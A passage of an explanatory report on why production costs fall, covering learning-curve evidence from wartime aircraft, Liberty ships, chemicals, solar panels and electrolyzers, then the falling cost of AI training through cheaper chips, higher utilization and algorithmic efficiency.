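The results also depend on how much experience manufacturers had before the war. US factories built about 60,000 planes before the war and about 300,000 during it, so Lafond and colleagues assumed that prior experience with every model equaled 20% of its wartime output. For example, factories made 680 P-61 fighters during the war, so they assumed 136 had been made earlier. Under other plausible assumptions, the time trend often accounts for more of the fall in costs, up to about 70%.

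Military demand wasn't completely independent of prices either. The military could choose the cheaper of two similar planes, and an efficient supplier could hope for more orders. Lafond and colleagues argue that both effects were small because factories were running near capacity and the military needed many kinds of equipment at once.

The study by Lafond and colleagues cannot separate experience from research, because it counts as experience anything that grows with a product's own output. They had no monthly research figures for individual products. Military research was growing fast, which could have inflated the estimates for both experience and time, though much of it aimed at better weapons rather than cheaper ones. This may not matter to a government deciding whether to place large orders, because orders that lead companies to do cost-cutting research still cut costs. But the effect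 varied greatly between products, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them. Manufacturers were also mostly mass-producing fixed designs, whereas many technologies that governments now want to make cheaper go through a succession of designs.

### Evidence from inside firms

Labor hours can fall because workers have better equipment, which a record of hours and output won't show. The Liberty ships, cargo vessels that US yards built in large numbers during World War II, became a standard example of learning after Rapping (1965) attributed their falling labor hours to production experience. Thompson (2001) re-examined the case in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, using archival records of the yards' investment in equipment and of the ships' quality. Adding the investment data changed the estimated rate of learning, and the quality data showed that the yards had achieved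 part of the gain in labor productivity by building worse ships. According to Lafond and colleagues, Thompson found that earlier work had greatly overestimated learning and that most of the gain came from added capital.

These records show that Rapping's estimate included more than learning. Learning may still have been important, because the managers who bought the equipment may have learned from earlier ships what to buy. Under Arrow's theory, in which new machines incorporate the lessons of old ones, some of that investment would count as learning. When Bahk and Gort studied individual plants and accounted for the vintage of each plant's capital, the time trend disappeared or even reversed. This suggests that what looks like learning across an industry may reach factories through improvements built into new machines.

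Management could matter too. In a 1945 study of wartime shipyards, Searle found that the rate of cost reduction varied more between yards than between types of ship within a yard.

The most direct evidence on research comes from a large producer of specialty chemicals. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000), in *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, fitted learning curves to 221 of the company's products, then used detailed cost and research records and information from staff to explain why some costs fell faster than others. Cost was most strongly linked to experience for products on which the company had run specific projects, particularly research into the production process. Production experience had generally neither prompted nor informed this research.

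Cumulative output still predicted which costs would fall, because products that had sold well were also likely to sell well in future. Suppose a $200,000 research project would save $1 per kilogram. The project would make money on a chemical expected to sell a million kilograms but lose money on one expected to sell 100,000. The company will therefore do research on its big sellers, and their costs will fall. A learning curve will fit the cost data even if nobody learns anything on the factory floor.

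This is strong evidence that a learning curve can arise without learning by doing, but it comes from a single company, and a shipyard or an aircraft plant may work differently. Defenders of experience curves can also fairly say that demand still lowered costs by making research worthwhile. On this account, however, the incentive to do research depends on how much a company expects to sell, not how much it has already made. A subsidy that everyone expects to end next year would add to cumulative output but give the company little reason to invest in research.

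*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) provides evidence for learning by doing itself by estimating how experience affected labor productivity and defect rates at a car assembly plant. Defect rates are useful because they aren't affected by profit margins or the prices of materials. By following one plant closely, the study also documented in unusual detail how what one shift learned passed to another.

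Even there, time and experience were hard to separate. Their estimated effects had opposite signs with weekly data but not with daily data. Lafond and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger number of observations. More observations can help only if output varies from day to day, since with perfectly steady output the two effects couldn't be separated however often output was measured. The study can show that a workforce improved with practice, but not how much practice contributed to decades of falling costs across an industry. Levitt and colleagues themselves suggested that cumulative output might merely accompany some deeper cause.

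### Breaking a cost down into engineering changes

Another approach is to find out what physically changed in the product. Engineers write its cost as a formula, measure each term at the start and end of a period, and calculate how much each term contributed to the change in cost. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik did this for solar panels.

A simplified formula for one part of a module's cost is

> silicon cost per watt = price per gram × grams per square meter ÷ watts per square meter

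In a hypothetical example, silicon falls from 5 cents to 4 cents a gram, manufacturers use 500 grams per square meter instead of 1,000, and each square meter produces 160 watts instead of 100. The silicon cost falls from 50 cents per watt to 12.5 cents, a factor of 4, which is the product of 1.25 from cheaper silicon, 2 from using less of it and 1.6 from higher efficiency. In logarithmic terms, the three changes account for 16%, 50% and 34% of the decline.

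This calculation doesn't rely on correlations, so a correlation between output and time doesn't affect it. It does need detailed records and a rule for dividing the savings when several changes interact. For example, halving the silicon saves $25 per square meter at the old silicon price but only $20 at the new one. Logarithms avoid that problem when the cost is a single product of terms, but the cost of a whole module is a sum that also includes glass, labor and equipment.

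Analysts then have to assign each physical change to research, scale or experience, which is harder. Higher efficiency may come mainly from laboratories, but thinner slices of silicon could come from a research project on saws or from operators who learned how thin they could cut without breaking the material. The formula doesn't distinguish between these causes, so analysts have to use their judgment.

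Drawing on earlier work, Atouife and Jenkins (2026) write in *The structure of technological learning* that innovation in design, automation and economies of scale account for most of the decline in solar module costs. For the rest of a solar installation, better system design and accumulated expertise in installation matter more. This suggests that a single learning rate for solar power combines different processes. But even a perfect breakdown can't show what would have happened if nobody had bought the panels. Atouife and Jenkins also cite evidence that solar companies financed their research from sales. If so, some of the improvements made in laboratories also depended on production.

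### Whose output counts as experience

Analysts using any of these methods assume they know which output to add up. Atouife and Jenkins examine this assumption for electrolyzers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The core of an alkaline electrolyzer, called the stack, uses a liquid electrolyte and relatively cheap materials such as nickel. A proton exchange membrane (PEM) stack uses a membrane with platinum and iridium, and needs a different manufacturing process. Building alkaline stacks may therefore teach manufacturers little about building PEM ones.

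Atouife and Jenkins don't estimate learning rates. They assume a rate of 20% for stacks, test 15% and 25% as well, and ask how much the choice of learning structure matters. If both types share one curve, PEM starts from about 24 gigawatts of installed capacity, nearly all of it alkaline. If each type learns separately, PEM starts from about 1 gigawatt and so passes through its early doublings far sooner. The results for Western PEM stacks, which start at about $600 per kilowatt, differ enormously:

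| Target cost per kilowatt | Investment needed, shared learning | Investment needed, separate learning |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | $60 billion | $3 billion |
| $100 | more than $890 billion | $41 billion |

The gap arises because both columns use the same learning rate, but a rate measured on one base doesn't carry over to another. If PEM capacity grew from 1 to 8.6 gigawatts while its cost halved, an analyst counting only PEM would find a learning rate of 20%. If alkaline capacity stayed the same, an analyst counting both types would see the total rise only from 24 to 31.6 gigawatts and would find a rate of 83%. The comparison by Atouife and Jenkins is best read as a warning against borrowing a learning rate from elsewhere, not as a forecast that separate learning would make PEM cheap.

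Most of the capital cost of an electrolyzer project lies outside the stack, in supporting equipment and in engineering, procurement and construction. Experience with standard equipment packages may spread widely because manufacturers can sell them around the world, but experience with local permits and construction crews probably spreads less. Atouife and Jenkins assume a 10% learning rate for all of these costs and compare a case in which each region learns only from its own projects with one in which all regions learn together. By 2030, the difference is about $215 per kilowatt for the United States but negligible for China, because these costs are already low there.

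The United States would have to install about 54 gigawatts of electrolyzers and spend $64 billion to bring its non-stack costs down to $1,000 per kilowatt through local learning. With global learning, the world would have to install 189 gigawatts and spend $224 billion, but other countries could pay for most of it. Electrolyzers are too new for their cost history to show which case is closer to the truth, so Atouife and Jenkins recommend testing any plan against several learning structures.

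## Cheaper computation: chips and how fully they are used

Cheaper computation is the easiest cause of falling training costs to measure, because chips have published speeds and roughly known prices. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). At 49% a year, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years.

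For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the peak speed of the AI chips that companies sold, covering 24 models, and divides by what buyers paid in constant 2025 dollars:

> performance per dollar = Σ (speed of a chip × units sold) ÷ Σ (price of a chip × units sold)

Speed here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. By this measure, a chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers has the same speed at both precisions. The 49% figure therefore excludes most of what developers gain by switching to lower precision.

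Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then by roughly 100% a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the previous generation, whose main product was the H100. Because the twelve quarters include only one such change, the estimated growth rate depends heavily on the method. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year instead of 49%.

*Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gave an earlier, lower estimate. It covered leading chips by release date, regardless of how many sold, and Epoch AI took one eighth of the price of an eight-chip server as the price of a chip. The newer series weights chips by spending and excludes server costs, so its higher figure of 49% doesn't show that progress has sped up. Over five years, a 30% annual improvement makes computation 3.7 times cheaper, while 49% makes it 7.3 times cheaper.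 A third series, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), counts only 32-bit operations, which keeps the comparison consistent but misses the faster formats that developers now use for training.

The longer record partly supports the higher rate. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 cost in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as fast, which makes it 37 times as cost-effective. That is also an improvement of about 49% a year over nine years, though some of the changes behind it can't happen again.

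### Where the speed came from

Nvidia's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a talk by its chief scientist Bill Dally, breaks down a 1,000-fold rise in the speed at which a single chip runs finished models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing* supplies the factor for sparsity:

| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Factor | Share in logarithmic terms |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 40% |
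| Instructions for matrix multiplication | 12.5 | 37% |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 | 13% |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2 | 10% |

These are a manufacturer's figures for peak speed when running models, and they don't measure cost or training speed. They still help distinguish gains that can recur from those that can't.

Shorter number formats save so much because the circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so going from 32 bits to 8 makes it about 16 times smaller. The gain within a single chip is smaller. Slides hosted by ACM, the computing society, list Nvidia's A100 at 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 624 trillion with 8-bit and 1,248 trillion with 4-bit. Nvidia's newest chips already use a 4-bit format, so the length can be halved only twice more before it reaches a single bit, and training may fail well before that.

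Matrix instructions save energy by spreading a fixed overhead over many multiplications. A chip uses energy to fetch and decode each instruction, however many multiplications it performs. Suppose this overhead is 20 times the energy of one multiplication. An instruction that performs one multiplication then uses 21 units of energy, while one that performs 100 uses 120 units, or 1.2 per multiplication. This is a 17.5-fold reduction, but adding more multiplications per instruction can save at most another sixth. Sparsity is also mostly a one-time gain. The chip can skip half of the multiplications if the model still works with half of its parameters set to zero.

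Shrinking transistors has been the most reliable source of repeated gains. Manufacturers have many times made features 30% narrower, which roughly doubles the number of transistors that fit in an area, since each takes up about half the space (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). But Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law* explains that smaller transistors no longer bring the speed they once did, because chips can tolerate only so much heat. The table's figure of 2.5 probably still understates their importance, since designers needed the extra transistors to build the matrix units. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* lists rising transistor counts, other manufacturing improvements and specialized design as causes of a 36% yearly rise in 16-bit speed.

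According to a summary of his lecture in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally now puts the gain at 5,000-fold over 12 years, and credits both 4-bit numbers and packages that hold several pieces of silicon. Putting two pieces in a package doubles the speed of what Nvidia sells as one chip, but it also doubles the silicon, so the cost of an operation falls much less than the speed rises.

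The table leaves out memory and the links between chips because they don't affect peak speed, but they determine how much of that speed a developer can use. Peak speed can be a poor guide to what chips deliver on a particular job. For example, Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

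### Experience and research in chip making

Experience lowers chip makers' costs mainly by reducing the share of chips that are faulty. When a memory chip is new, as much as 90% of output can be defective, and with practice the share can fall below 10%. If the cost of processing a silicon wafer stays the same, a fall from 90% to 10% means each working chip costs a ninth as much.

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured this learning with quarterly shipments from 32 firms, covering seven generations of memory chips between 1974 and 1992. The firms kept their costs secret, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares. In their model of competition, a firm with a larger share charges a larger markup:

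> marginal cost = price × (1 − market share ÷ 1.8)

The 1.8 measures how strongly buyers respond to price, and marginal cost is what remains after subtracting the future savings from what the firm learns by making an extra unit. Suppose a pioneer with half the market charges $10, and later has a tenth of the market and charges $5. Its price has halved, but its marginal cost has fallen only 35%, from $7.22 to $4.72.

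They found an average learning rate of 20%. A firm gained about 0.3 times as much experience from a unit made by another firm, at home or abroad, as from one of its own. If a firm has made 10 million chips and its rivals have made 90 million, its effective experience is 10 + 0.3 × 90 = 37 million chips, most of it from rivals. If the firm then doubles its own cumulative output while its rivals make no more chips, its effective experience rises to 47 million and its cost falls by 7%, rather than the 20% it would fall if effective experience doubled.

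Adding a time trend barely changed the average learning rate, which fell to 18%, but it greatly changed the estimates for some generations. The rate for 1-megabit chips dropped from 18% to 1%, while the rate for 4-megabit chips rose from 19% to 32%. Nordhaus's argument implies this kind of instability. Irwin and Klenow also had no figures for research that firms did after production began, so their estimates count any savings from that research as coming from experience.

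Little of the learning carried over to the next generation of chip. Experience with the previous generation made an economically meaningful difference in only two of seven cases. By contrast, Gruber's *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (1998) found widespread learning between generations for another kind of memory. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later study of the industry Irwin and Klenow examined, found less learning once it accounted for firms making several products at once.

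AI chips come from foundries, which manufacture other companies' designs. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) uses 17,089 survey responses from buyers between 2004 and 2019 to estimate foundries' learning rate. The rate is 4.5% if a foundry learns only from making one technology, 12.4% if it also learns from its other technologies, and 22.3% if it learns from foreign foundries too. The estimate rises because foundries in countries that started late charged lower prices from the outset. A newcomer with low and slowly falling prices seems to learn little if only its own output counts, but its low starting price is evidence of learning if foreign output counts too.

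That foreign learning need not come from production. Goldberg and colleagues count better equipment from suppliers as part of it and concede that it may be general learning. Pillai, in *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, goes further and attributes progress in processors to chipmakers repeatedly buying better machines from equipment makers.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that the density of transistors on chips kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. It defines research productivity as an industry's growth rate divided by its effective number of researchers. By this measure, research productivity fell to less than an eighteenth of its early-1970s level.

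Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that steady exponential growth is a strange baseline. After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense, and the next doubling adds as much density as all the earlier ones together, so it is unsurprising that the next one takes more people. This is a fair objection to the word "harder". But percentage gains are what matter for training costs, because doubling performance halves the bill whatever the starting point.

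Neither side's numbers show how much of the progress research caused, because chip output was also growing fast. The evidence is consistent with experience raising yields within a generation of chips, while research and new equipment make the next generation possible. The two largest factors in Nvidia's breakdown, number formats and matrix instructions, are design changes that nobody would discover just by making more of the old chip, though sales helped pay for the design work.

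### The price of a chip and the cost of making it

Nvidia charges far more for its chips than they cost to make. In its fiscal year to January 2024, it had revenue of $61 billion and spent $17 billion making what it sold, an average of 28 cents per dollar of sales. It spent another $9 billion on research. If competition cut its gross margin from 72% to 40%, buyers would pay 54% less for the same chip.

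Margins also distort comparisons between chips. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. But Google's price is what it pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's includes Nvidia's profit. If the GB300 sold at 28 cents on the dollar, it would come out ahead of the TPU. (The 28 cents is a company-wide average from an earlier year, so this is only a rough check.)

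The H100 became 25% more cost-effective between early 2023 and late 2025, even though the chip itself did not change. According to Epoch AI, its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000, and general inflation accounts for the rest of the improvement.

A $26,000 chip that runs for four years costs 74 cents an hour, but DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour. The difference has to cover servers, networks, buildings, power, idle hours and the owner's profit. Epoch AI warns that chip prices leave out substantial costs like these. Rents also depend on scarcity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that demand still exceeds supply and that a single company in Taiwan makes almost all the chips.

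Memory has also been scarce since late 2025, partly because manufacturers shifted capacity to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. When factories are full, extra demand raises the price of memory even if each unit costs no more to make. If memory accounts for 30% of a chip designer's spending on parts and its price doubles, the parts cost 30% more, which would cancel most of a year's progress at the older 30% rate. Epoch AI's series ends in 2025, so it can't show how much of the price increase reached developers.

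### Utilization

Outsiders can estimate a run's utilization from the size of the model, the amount of training data and the chip-hours used. Training a language model takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The run used 2.66 million chip-hours, so each chip averaged 343 trillion operations per second, or 35% of its 16-bit peak.

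The same calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, with 15.6 trillion tokens and 30.84 million chip-hours, also gives about 35%. DeepSeek's 11-fold advantage in chip-hours therefore came almost entirely from needing fewer operations. But V3 did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is twice as high, and its utilization was 17% of that peak. Lower precision can reduce measured utilization even when it makes a run faster, because it raises the peak used for comparison.

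Meta itself reported 38% to 43% utilization for Llama 3.1 405B while training was running. Interruptions probably explain part of the gap between that range and 35%.

Chips spend much of their time waiting for memory. The A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but its memory delivers only 2 trillion bytes per second, so it has to perform 156 operations per byte to stay busy. Training alternates between work that exceeds this ratio and work that falls far below it. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices allows about 1,365 operations per byte, because the chip reuses each number many times. Adding two lists of numbers takes one operation for every 6 bytes moved, so the chip runs at about 0.1% of its peak.

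Attention used to be especially wasteful. It compares every token in a text with every other, and for 8,192 tokens this produces a table of 67 million entries. Older programs wrote the table to the chip's main memory, read it back to rescale it, and read it again for the next step. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, works through the table in small blocks that fit in fast memory on the chip. It keeps running totals for the rescaling, so it never has to store the whole table. When training later needs the entries again, it recalculates them, which takes more operations but less time. (Analysts can count this gain as better utilization or as a better algorithm, but not as both.)

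Such programs, called kernels, need rewriting for new hardware. The second version of FlashAttention reached 50% to 73% of peak speed on the A100 but only about 35% on the faster H100. A third version, written for the H100, reached up to 75%. These figures are for the attention step alone.

Chips also wait for one another. At 2 bytes per parameter, a model with 405 billion parameters fills 810 gigabytes, while an H100 holds 80, so developers have to split the model. One method, pipeline parallelism, gives each group of chips a few layers and passes batches of text along the line. The later groups have nothing to do until the first batch arrives, and the earlier ones finish first. With p groups and m batches, the idle share is

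> (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

With eight groups of chips, increasing the number of batches from eight to 56 reduces the time the chips are idle from 47% to 11%. Developers can also split each layer across chips, or give copies of the model different text, and schedule the chips to exchange results while they compute. But developers can't keep adding batches, because beyond some point the model learns less per token as the total batch gets larger. When Meta doubled the number of chips from 8,192 to 16,384 and kept the total batch the same, each chip had less work between exchanges, and utilization fell from 43% to 41%.

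A developer who raises utilization from 35% to 50% cuts the cost of computation by 30%, nearly as much as a year of chip improvement at the 49% rate. Going from 50% to 100% would halve the remaining cost, but no developer reaches 100% because some steps will always spend more time moving data than calculating. Faster chips also tend to undo part of the gain in utilization unless memory and networks speed up equally.

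## How much less computation the same performance needs

Better chips and higher utilization lower the price of an operation, while higher algorithmic efficiency reduces the number of operations needed. No data sheet lists algorithmic efficiency, so researchers have to infer it by comparing models from different years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that published estimates of the annual improvement range from 3-fold to 60-fold. At 3-fold a year, the compute needed for a given performance falls to 1/243 of its original level in five years, and at 60-fold a year the same reduction takes 16 months.

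### Reaching an old standard with new methods

The most direct method is to choose an old level of performance, train newer designs until they reach it, and count the operations. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in 2020, using AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, as the standard. They re-implemented popular open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It therefore halved roughly every 15 months, or shrank by a factor of 1.7 a year.

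This method needs no statistical model, but it measures only how much less compute developers now need to match AlexNet's performance. The reduction could be larger or smaller at a higher standard of performance, and it also depends on the task. For translation from English to French, Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 transformer (the design behind today's language models) needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 model to reach the same performance, which means the compute needed halved every six months.

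Retraining many models is expensive, so later researchers fitted equations to published results. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu related the performance of image classifiers to their compute, their data and their date. They estimated that the compute needed halves every 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. To convert a halving time to a yearly gain:

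> yearly gain = 2^(12 ÷ halving time in months)

Nine months is therefore a gain of 2.5 times a year, and the interval runs from 1.4 to 8 times.

### How a date becomes a multiplier on compute

Ho and colleagues used the same approach for language models. They measured performance by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token of a text. Their starting point was a scaling law, an equation that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted in 2022 to link loss to the size of a training run:

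> L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the error from having too small a network, and the third is the error from having too little text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text.

To allow for better methods, Ho and colleagues let both errors shrink with time. If t is the number of years since some starting date, the equation becomes

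> L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−a×t) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b×t)

where a and b are the yearly rates at which the two errors fall when N and D stay the same. The last term is equal to

> B / (D × e^((b/β)×t))^β

so t years of better methods reduce the error by as much as multiplying the training data by e^((b/β)×t). The same rearrangement turns a into a multiplier on parameters. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two multipliers combine:

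> yearly gain = e^(a/α + b/β)

Suppose that the data error falls by 3% a year, the network error falls by 2% a year, and α and β are both 0.05. A year of better methods is then equivalent to e^0.6 = 1.8 times the data and e^0.4 = 1.5 times the parameters, or 2.7 times the compute. If α and β were 0.10, the same improvement would be equivalent to only 1.6 times the compute. An estimate of algorithmic efficiency therefore depends as much on how strongly loss responds to scale as on how fast loss falls over time.

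Ho and colleagues collected over 400 models and had enough information to use 231 of them, published between 2012 and 2023. They used the models' losses on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. To choose among about 90 versions of the equation, they left out one model at a time and predicted its loss from the others. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), which means the computation needed falls by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3). Pooling the ten best versions gave a similar halving time of 7.8 months, but with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

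Ho and colleagues' results, extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, imply that the compute needed for the same performance fell by a factor of about 22,000. They caution that no comparison in their data shows a reduction of even 10,000 times. The extrapolation assumes that an improvement saves the same percentage of compute at every scale, which is probably wrong.

Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it probably contributed more to performance than algorithms did. To estimate each factor's share, Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over all the orders in which the factors could be added. They attribute 60–95% of the improvement to more compute and data, and 5–40% to algorithms.

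"Algorithms" here includes better data. Ho and colleagues attribute 17% of the improvement between a 2012 network and GPT-3 to greater data efficiency and only 2% to greater parameter efficiency. Cleaner text and a better way of learning from text have the same effect in their equation, so the 17% may include both. The estimate also covers only pre-training, so it leaves out gains from post-training.

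### When better developers choose different budgets

Developers tended to introduce new methods and larger training runs at the same time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate, as are those of output and time in learning curves. Whitfill (2025) also points out, in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, that the equation treats all developers as equally efficient in any given year, though some have better methods than others. If their methods also influence how much compute and data they use, the estimate will be biased.

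Whitfill shows this with a simplified equation that keeps only the data term:

> log L = log B − β × log D − b×t − β×ε

Here ε is a developer's unobserved advantage over the average developer of its year. If developers with better methods also train on more data, part of their advantage will look like an effect of data, so the estimate of β will be too high and the estimated rate of progress, b/β, too low. The opposite happens if weaker developers use more data to compensate for their methods. Whitfill finds both patterns plausible. A company with good data engineering probably has good algorithms too, but a company that already leads with a modest dataset has little reason to pay for a larger one.

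In simulations with a true rate of progress of 45% a year, Whitfill gets an estimate of 93% when data and unobserved efficiency have a correlation of −0.5, and 16.5% when the correlation is +0.5. The figures depend on how much Whitfill assumes developers differ.

There is some evidence that the bias inflates the estimate of progress. In experiments that vary the size of a run while keeping the algorithms fixed, β is about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimate it at about 0.04. As a first pass, Whitfill suggests that they may have overstated progress by a factor of about nine, in which case the halving time would be more than six years.

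A nine-fold correction is probably wrong, though. It changes β but leaves b alone, whereas in Whitfill's own equations the bias affects both. The fitted equation has to reproduce the average yearly fall in loss, so if the estimate gives too little weight to data, it gives too much to time. Writing g for the yearly growth in log D, Whitfill's formulas imply

> estimated rate + g = (true rate + g) × (true β ÷ estimated β)

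The simulation results imply that g is about 0.95. If the estimated rate is 0.9, roughly the figure Whitfill attributes to Ho and colleagues, and the true β is nine times the estimate, the true rate is 1.85/9 − 0.95 = −0.74. That would mean algorithms got much worse every year, so this bias can't account for the whole gap between 0.37 and 0.04. It could still be serious, because a true β of only twice the estimate would bring the true rate down to about zero.

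Part of the gap may have a harmless explanation. Ho and colleagues generally leave out E because they can't estimate it reliably from their data. If E accounts for 1.7 of a total loss of 2.0, a 10% cut in the remaining error lowers the total by only 1.5%, so a fit without E will give a much smaller β. But it will also give a smaller b, and the ratio between them will hardly change. Ho and colleagues report that including E makes no practical difference to their halving time.

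Whitfill recommends running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or finding something that changed developers' compute but not their algorithms, as wartime orders changed factories' output. Experiments that retrain models with and without a single innovation are a step toward the first approach.

### Benchmarks instead of loss

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, are closer than loss to what users want from a model, and they also reflect post-training. But each benchmark is useful only for a short time, since early models fail nearly all of it and later ones solve nearly all of it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale:

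> score = σ(slope × (capability of the model − difficulty of the benchmark))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models were tested on several of the same benchmarks, 1,324 scores are enough to estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together. The estimated capability is 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

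The next step relates capability to training compute F:

> capability = k × ln F + b

In this equation, k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, Ho, Denain and colleagues compared models of different sizes that the same developer had trained with the same recipe. This largely avoids Whitfill's problem, because the quality of the algorithms hardly varies within such a family. They had enough data for only three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168.

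With k known, b follows for any model whose capability and compute are known. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. Doubling compute raises capability by 0.168 × ln 2 = 0.116, so a year of better algorithms was worth about 2.6 doublings, or

> e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 times the compute

The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 to 50 times, mainly because k differs between model families. LLaMA 2 alone gives a gain of 4 times a year, and LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20 times. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

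A developer can take the lead by spending more, so the most capable model isn't always the most efficient. When Ho, Denain and colleagues instead tracked the most efficient models at each date (those with the highest b), their estimate rose to a factor of 9 a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

### Catching up with an earlier model

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*, distinguishes frontier progress from catch-up progress. Frontier progress is the contribution of better algorithms to the capability of the best models. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because it compares two models that exist, the original and a later one that matches it with less compute. Measuring frontier progress would require knowing what developers could have achieved with old methods and far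 more compute than they ever used.

Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score of 5, 10, 15 and so on, Scher identified the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. Across these lines, the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a median factor of 16 a year and a weighted average factor of 57, which Scher rounds to 60. All the models date from 2023 to 2025.

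The individual lines vary enormously. For a score of 20, eight models released over 28 months give a gain of 8.6 times a year. For a score of 45, six models released within seven months give a gain of 30,000 times a year. Removing the score of 45 would lower the weighted average from 57 to about 25, so the median of 16 is the safer summary.

xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach a score of 45. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also passed 45 and, by Epoch AI's estimates, used far less compute. Scher acknowledges that algorithms did not improve that much in a week. When the first model to reach a score used more compute than it needed, the next developer's progress looks faster than it was. Excluding Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, another model that critics considered wasteful, lowers the weighted average to 44 but leaves the median at 16.

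Errors in the compute estimates can also exaggerate progress, because a model whose compute is underestimated is more likely to set a record. In an early version of the analysis, a couple of such errors raised the result to about 200 times a year. Later models may also score well partly because developers trained them on the kinds of tasks in the index. Scher's overall estimate for catch-up progress is 20 times a year, with an 80% confidence interval of 2 to 200.

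Ho, Denain and colleagues tried nearly the same method and found 2- to 400-fold gains per year, with a median of about 10-fold. They put the result in an appendix because they considered it unreliable. Scher objects that their main estimate depends on just twelve models for k. Both criticisms are fair, and the two sets of results overlap almost completely.

In one example of fast catch-up, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, and the newer model outperformed the older one with about a tenth of the training compute. That corresponds to a 40-fold gain in training efficiency per year. The newer model reasons at length before it answers, but the two were about equally capable even before post-training, so reasoning can't explain the whole reduction in compute. Reasoning does make the newer model more expensive to use, because it costs about as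 much per token as the older one and writes many more tokens per answer.

### Distillation and the cost of the teacher

Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress partly because of distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns from the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). DeepSeek used this method to pass reasoning ability from R1 to V3. A teacher can supply a complete solution to a problem, or a probability for every possible next word, whereas ordinary text contains only the word that actually came next. The student therefore learns more from each example and needs less compute to reach a given performance.

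Suppose the first model to reach some level of performance took 10 units of compute to train. A year later, better methods let a developer reach the same level with 4 units, or with 1 unit if the first model serves as a teacher. The student's training run uses a tenth of the original's compute, with a factor of 2.5 coming from better methods and a factor of 4 from the teacher. This doesn't count the 10 units used to train the teacher. Including them would bring the total for a single student to 11 units, more than the original model took. If ten students shared the teacher's compute equally, the total would be 2 units each.

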